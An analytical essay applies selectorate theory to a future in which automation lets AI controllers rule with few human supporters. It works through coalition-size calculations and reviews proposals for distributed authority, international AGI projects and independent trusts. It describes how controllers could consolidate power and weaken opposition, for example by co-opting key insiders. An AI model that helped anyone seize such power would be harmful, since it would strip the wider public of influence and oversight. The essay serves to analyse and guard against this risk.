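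Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues ask how each group would change the rules if it could do so alone. Leaders want a small winning coalition and a large selectorate, because both let them spend less. People outside the coalition want the opposite, because they receive only public goods. Supporters also want a small selectorate, which improves their chances of a place in the next leader's coalition, but whether they want a larger coalition depends on how large it already is.

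Adding a supporter shrinks the private reward each of the others gets, but it also weakens the loyalty norm, so the leader has to spend more in total. The first effect is stronger in small coalitions and the second in large ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of a royal court. The king always wants a small court, and at first his courtiers do too. If the court grows past a certain size anyway, the courtiers' private rewards are already thin, so they begin to favour further growth, which would make the king work harder for them.

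The worked example shows the same pattern with its original figures: a budget of 1,000, a public good that costs 100, a selectorate of a million and a discount factor of one half.

| Supporters needed (W) | Benefit to each supporter | Benefit to each outsider | Leader's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.49 | 0.50 | 726 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 1.49 | 556 |
| 200 | 2.90 | 1.94 | 438 |
| 1,000 | 3.04 | 2.76 | 160 |
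| 10,000 | 3.15 | 3.12 | 19 |

To find the turning point, put the leader's total spending into the formula for a supporter's benefit, v:

v = √(R/p) × (W + p)^1.5 / [√W × (W + 2p)]

At the lowest point of this curve, the slope of log v is zero, which means that:

1.5/(W + p) = 0.5/W + 1/(W + 2p)

Multiplying out, the W² terms cancel and leave W = 2p. With p at 100, the turning point is 200 supporters. (As a check, both sides of the equation then equal 0.005.)

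A supporter's benefit falls by 47 per cent as the coalition grows from 10 to 200, then rises by only 8 per cent as it grows from 200 to 10,000. Further growth would never raise the benefit above about 3.16. Supporters in a coalition of fewer than 62 already get more than that, so with these figures they could not gain from any enlargement.

The turning point depends on the price of the public good and on patience. For a large selectorate, it is W = p/(3δ − 1), where p is the price and δ is the discount factor. If the public good cost 10,000, the turning point would be 20,000 supporters. At the original price, a discount factor of 0.9 lowers it to 59. With a discount factor of a third or less, there is no turning point, so supporters always prefer a smaller coalition.

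Patience also weakens the claim that a small inner circle has nothing to gain from enlargement. A leader with ten patient supporters can keep almost 99 per cent of her budget, so they would gain a great deal if she had to spend more. With a discount factor of 0.9, each of the ten gets 1.14 a round. Each would get 0.78 in a coalition of 59 but 1.82 in a coalition of a thousand. They would resist gradual growth but welcome a single jump to more than about 310, if they all kept their places. The leader would oppose the jump because it would cut her surplus from 99 to 70 per cent of the budget.

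### Before and after the number falls

Suppose a controller needs a thousand supporters today, and automation will soon reduce that number to ten. With the original discount factor of one half, each supporter now gets 3.04 a round. The ten who remain will get 5.49 each, and the other 990 will get 0.50 each, about five-sixths less than they get now. A supporter would accept the change only if he thought his chance of being among the ten was at least 51 per cent. If the controller chose at random, his chance would be 1 per cent.

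Most of the thousand therefore have a strong reason to defend the institutions that make them necessary. They would do so because they fear exclusion, since enlarging the coalition further would bring them very little. Once the coalition has shrunk to ten, those who lost their places would still want a larger one but could no longer demand it, and the ten would have little reason to help them.

A commitment to broad deliberation would therefore have to come before the winning coalition shrinks, while the people who want it can still threaten to withdraw their support. The controller could weaken their resistance by privately promising ten of them a permanent place in the coalition. She would choose the ten whose opposition she feared most, leaving the others without their most powerful allies.

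The controllers may also be in a hurry. The forum post *on selectorate theory and the narrowing window* points out that AI depends on centralised infrastructure that is easy to attack. It predicts a race to consolidate power before this vulnerability becomes critical. If so, both a controller and her opponents would want to settle the rules early.

It may already be too late to rely on insiders at AI companies to push for a larger coalition. By the earlier estimate, a company's winning coalition is 5 to 50 people, which is below the turning point in the example. Its directors and largest investors would gain from keeping the coalition small unless they were very patient, cared unusually strongly about public goods or expected to lose their places in it. Pressure for a larger coalition is more likely to come from ordinary employees, governments and voters. A government that depends on tens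 of millions of voters has a coalition far above the turning point, and those voters would lose heavily if rulers no longer needed officials and soldiers, and elections no longer decided who rules.

### When rulers have widened their coalitions

Rulers sometimes share power, and the evidence suggests that they do so mainly because they fear the public. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that a leader who fears a revolution should enlarge the coalition, because that commits her to policies that make the public more content. A leader who fears a coup should instead purge disloyal supporters and pay the rest more.

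To test this, they used 7,269 yearly observations from 162 countries. They first used protests, economic conditions, the leader's health and time in office, and existing coalition size to estimate each leader's risk of a revolution and of a coup. They then measured how coalition size, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed over three years. When the estimated risk of revolution was ten percentage points higher, the coalition grew by about 0.014 more. When the estimated risk of a coup was ten points higher, it shrank by about 0.039 more.

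Medium-sized coalitions were the least stable. After accounting for other influences, the variance of changes in coalition size was about ten times as large at 0.4 on the scale as at 0.8. This fits the model, in which supporters in medium-sized coalitions get the least and may gain from a change in either direction. When the two threats were about equal, institutions changed a lot, but in a direction that was hard to predict.

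The estimates of risk are weak, since the measured factors explain less than a tenth of the variation in revolutions and coups, leaving aside lasting differences between countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected this, because a leader who sees a coup coming will usually prevent it. That is plausible, but it means poor predictions can't count against the theory. The coalition scale is based on institutions such as independent election bodies and opposition parties, so it doesn't show what happens when a leader goes from needing fifty people to needing ten.

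If the pattern holds for AI controllers, automation would remove the main reason rulers have had for sharing power. Crowds rarely defeat an army that is willing to shoot, so revolutions usually succeed only when soldiers and officials stand aside. A controller with obedient machines would have much less to fear from the public but could still fear the few engineers or commanders with access to the machines. The 2022 results suggest that she would respond by shrinking her coalition further.

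In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory, a leader might also be more willing to widen the coalition when she is thought to be dying. She loses her supporters' loyalty because she can't reward them for much longer. She can win new support by enlarging the coalition, and most of the disadvantages will fall on her successor. An AI controller near the end of a fixed term might similarly agree to limits that would mainly restrict the next controller.

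### What could make a commitment last

In the selectorate model, everyone acts on the present situation, so a promise a controller made when she needed a thousand people's support has no force once she needs only ten. A commitment can still affect her if it changes the situation, for example by changing how many supporters she needs or removing resources from her budget.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe a similar argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2005). When the poor are briefly strong enough to revolt, the rich can promise to share their wealth, but the poor have no reason to believe them. The rich therefore have to concede political power. By this reasoning, employees who can still stop an AI company should ask for a permanent veto instead of a promise to hold a debate later. Even a veto could fail if the company stopped needing anyone who would enforce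 it.

AI systems might do the enforcing. Tom Davidson proposed in a Future of Life Institute podcast that companies and governments hand work over to AI systems that follow the law and the organisation's rules, rather than the commands of a chief executive or president. These systems would report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Davidson thinks they should be in place before AI progress becomes very fast.

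Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2023 that advanced AI could preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely. Forethought cites their argument and warns that a dictator could use this ability to stay in power. The same method could in principle protect a charter that required regular public deliberation. But a charter that nobody could change would also preserve any mistakes in it, and the long reflection is supposed to lock in as little as possible. It would be safer to protect only a few rules, such as a ban on irreversible decisions until an assembly has reported, and to let later assemblies amend them.

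A commitment may help even if it can be broken. Forethought thinks many people would seize power only if they happened to find an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards could prevent most attempts. It also argues that powerful people have a reason to accept limits while nobody knows who will be in a position to take over. This motive disappears once one project is clearly ahead, which is another reason to make commitments early.

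### Keeping more people necessary

Forethought's 2025 report on coups recommends distributing authority within AI projects. A strong independent board would oversee the leaders, and employees would keep their influence over development even after AI could replace them. Different human teams would control different stages of a model's development, and several people would have to approve access to versions without safeguards. In the model's terms, these rules would keep W above the number of people the technology requires.

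The people already in charge would have a reason to resist a larger coalition. In the worked example, enlarging it from 10 to 50 would more than double each outsider's benefit, from 0.50 to 1.10, but would cut each existing supporter's by two-fifths, from 5.49 to 3.29. The proposal's main weakness is that the people giving approvals would be necessary only because of the rules. A chief executive could argue that human approvals were slowing the company down and gradually remove the requirement. Forethought therefore wants developers to make the safeguards cheap and efficient, so that leaders have fewer excuses for dropping them. Writing the safeguards into a law or a government contract would also help, since the company couldn't change it alone.

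Forethought also recommends sharing access to AI capabilities, with different rules for different uses:

- Most people could use systems that give strategic advice.
- Employees and auditors would have access to systems that do AI research, so that they could look for secret loyalties.
- Defenders of critical computer systems would get hacking tools before anyone else.
- Several government bodies would oversee military systems, which would not be widely available.

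Shared access wouldn't necessarily increase the number of people a controller has to please. It would mainly preserve the credible challengers who give her a reason to spend. Access could also help voters and legislators notice that they were losing influence in time to object.

The weakness is that a company can usually withdraw access or keep its best system to itself. Giving others a copy of the model would be much harder to reverse, but it would also make misuse harder to stop. Forethought's compromise is to share dangerous capabilities with several trusted groups. This protects against a single ruler only if the groups are independent of that ruler.

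A controller might prefer to offer a change that only looks like power-sharing, such as inviting ten thousand people to apply for a council of ten. Like a rigged election in which everyone can vote, this would enlarge the selectorate but not the winning coalition.

### An international project with temporary rules

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what should happen if the first project to build general AI becomes so powerful that it is in effect a world government. It tentatively favours a project run by several democracies under temporary rules that they would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. If one member became authoritarian, the others could resist, and the temporary rules would let the members design a permanent system later with AI's help.

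Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries didn't have disproportionate power. The shares would be fixed because advanced AI could allow very fast population growth, including of digital citizens. If votes followed population, a country could win control by creating more people. But fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

The essay favours democracies partly on the grounds that the United States would probably reject a global vote. It also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from moving beyond a single ruler. Going from one person to a hundred million increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, whereas then including the rest of humanity increases it less than a hundredfold. But the project would still depend on very few people if the leaders of its member countries no longer had to fear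 losing elections.

The model for the temporary rules is Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States at first held 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions required a supermajority. The other members accepted these terms quickly because the United States agreed to renegotiate them. Talks on permanent agreements began in 1969, and the agreements took effect in 1973.

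Intelsat shows that a dominant country can keep a promise to renegotiate. But satellites did not free the United States from needing allies, whereas an AI project might free its leading member from that need within a few years. Renegotiating in year seven would be of little use if the leading country could run everything alone by year four. The members could instead agree to start talks when AI reaches a certain level of capability, although they might then argue about whether it had reached that level.

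The project's authority should also lapse if the talks fail. Otherwise, the country that benefits from the temporary rules would have no reason to agree to different ones.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly and preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. These aims conflict to some extent. A monopoly removes rival developers, who are the most obvious challengers, so preventing dictatorship depends on whether the member governments can restrain one another. Forethought's report on coups advises against centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

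Sharing power among many governments could also prevent the deliberation. If ten governments each have an 80 per cent chance of approving it and decide independently, the chance that all ten approve is only 11 per cent. Some governments would fear awkward conclusions about religion, equality or their own legitimacy. The temporary rules might then last for decades because the governments could not agree on how to replace them.

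The founding agreement could avoid this by using different voting rules for different decisions. Any three governments might be able to convene an assembly, while an irreversible step such as claiming other star systems would require nearly all of them. If each government had the same 80 per cent chance of agreeing, at least three of the ten would almost certainly support an assembly. An even better rule would hold the assembly on a fixed date unless a large majority voted to cancel it.

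### Money and computing power set aside in advance

Controllers could also fund a broad deliberation before they become secure, by giving money, company shares or computing power to an independent trust that would have to spend them on it. Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for this, so it has no clear sponsor, but AI companies and their founders already use trusts and foundations for other purposes.

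The fund would take part of the budget out of the leader's control without enlarging the winning coalition. If a trust received 100 of the 1,000 in the worked example and spent it on public goods every round, each outsider would get a benefit of at least 1.0 even if the leader provided nothing, twice what outsiders get from a leader with ten supporters. A deliberation would be worth this much only if people valued it as highly as other public goods.

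A leader with ten supporters would find the fund tempting, because 100 is four times what she would otherwise spend on public goods. She could freeze its accounts or replace its trustees. The founders could make this harder by holding the assets in several countries and letting an independent body choose the trustees. Computing power is easier to take back than money, since whoever runs the data centre can switch it off. A fund of company shares would grow with the economy if AI made it much richer, but the shares would be worthless if the controllers stopped respecting property rights.

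The fund's trustees could also be too few or too similar. If five people chose who takes part and which questions they discuss, they would have a great deal of influence over a debate meant to belong to everyone. The trust's charter could reduce this problem by requiring a lottery for seats and publication of all findings.

Setting money aside in advance would settle who pays, but that is the easier part of the problem when the controller is very rich. She could still arrest the participants or ignore their conclusions. The trust should therefore begin holding assemblies while the controllers still need many people, instead of saving all its money for a safer time. If a controller cancelled an assembly during that period, employees, officials and voters could punish her for it.
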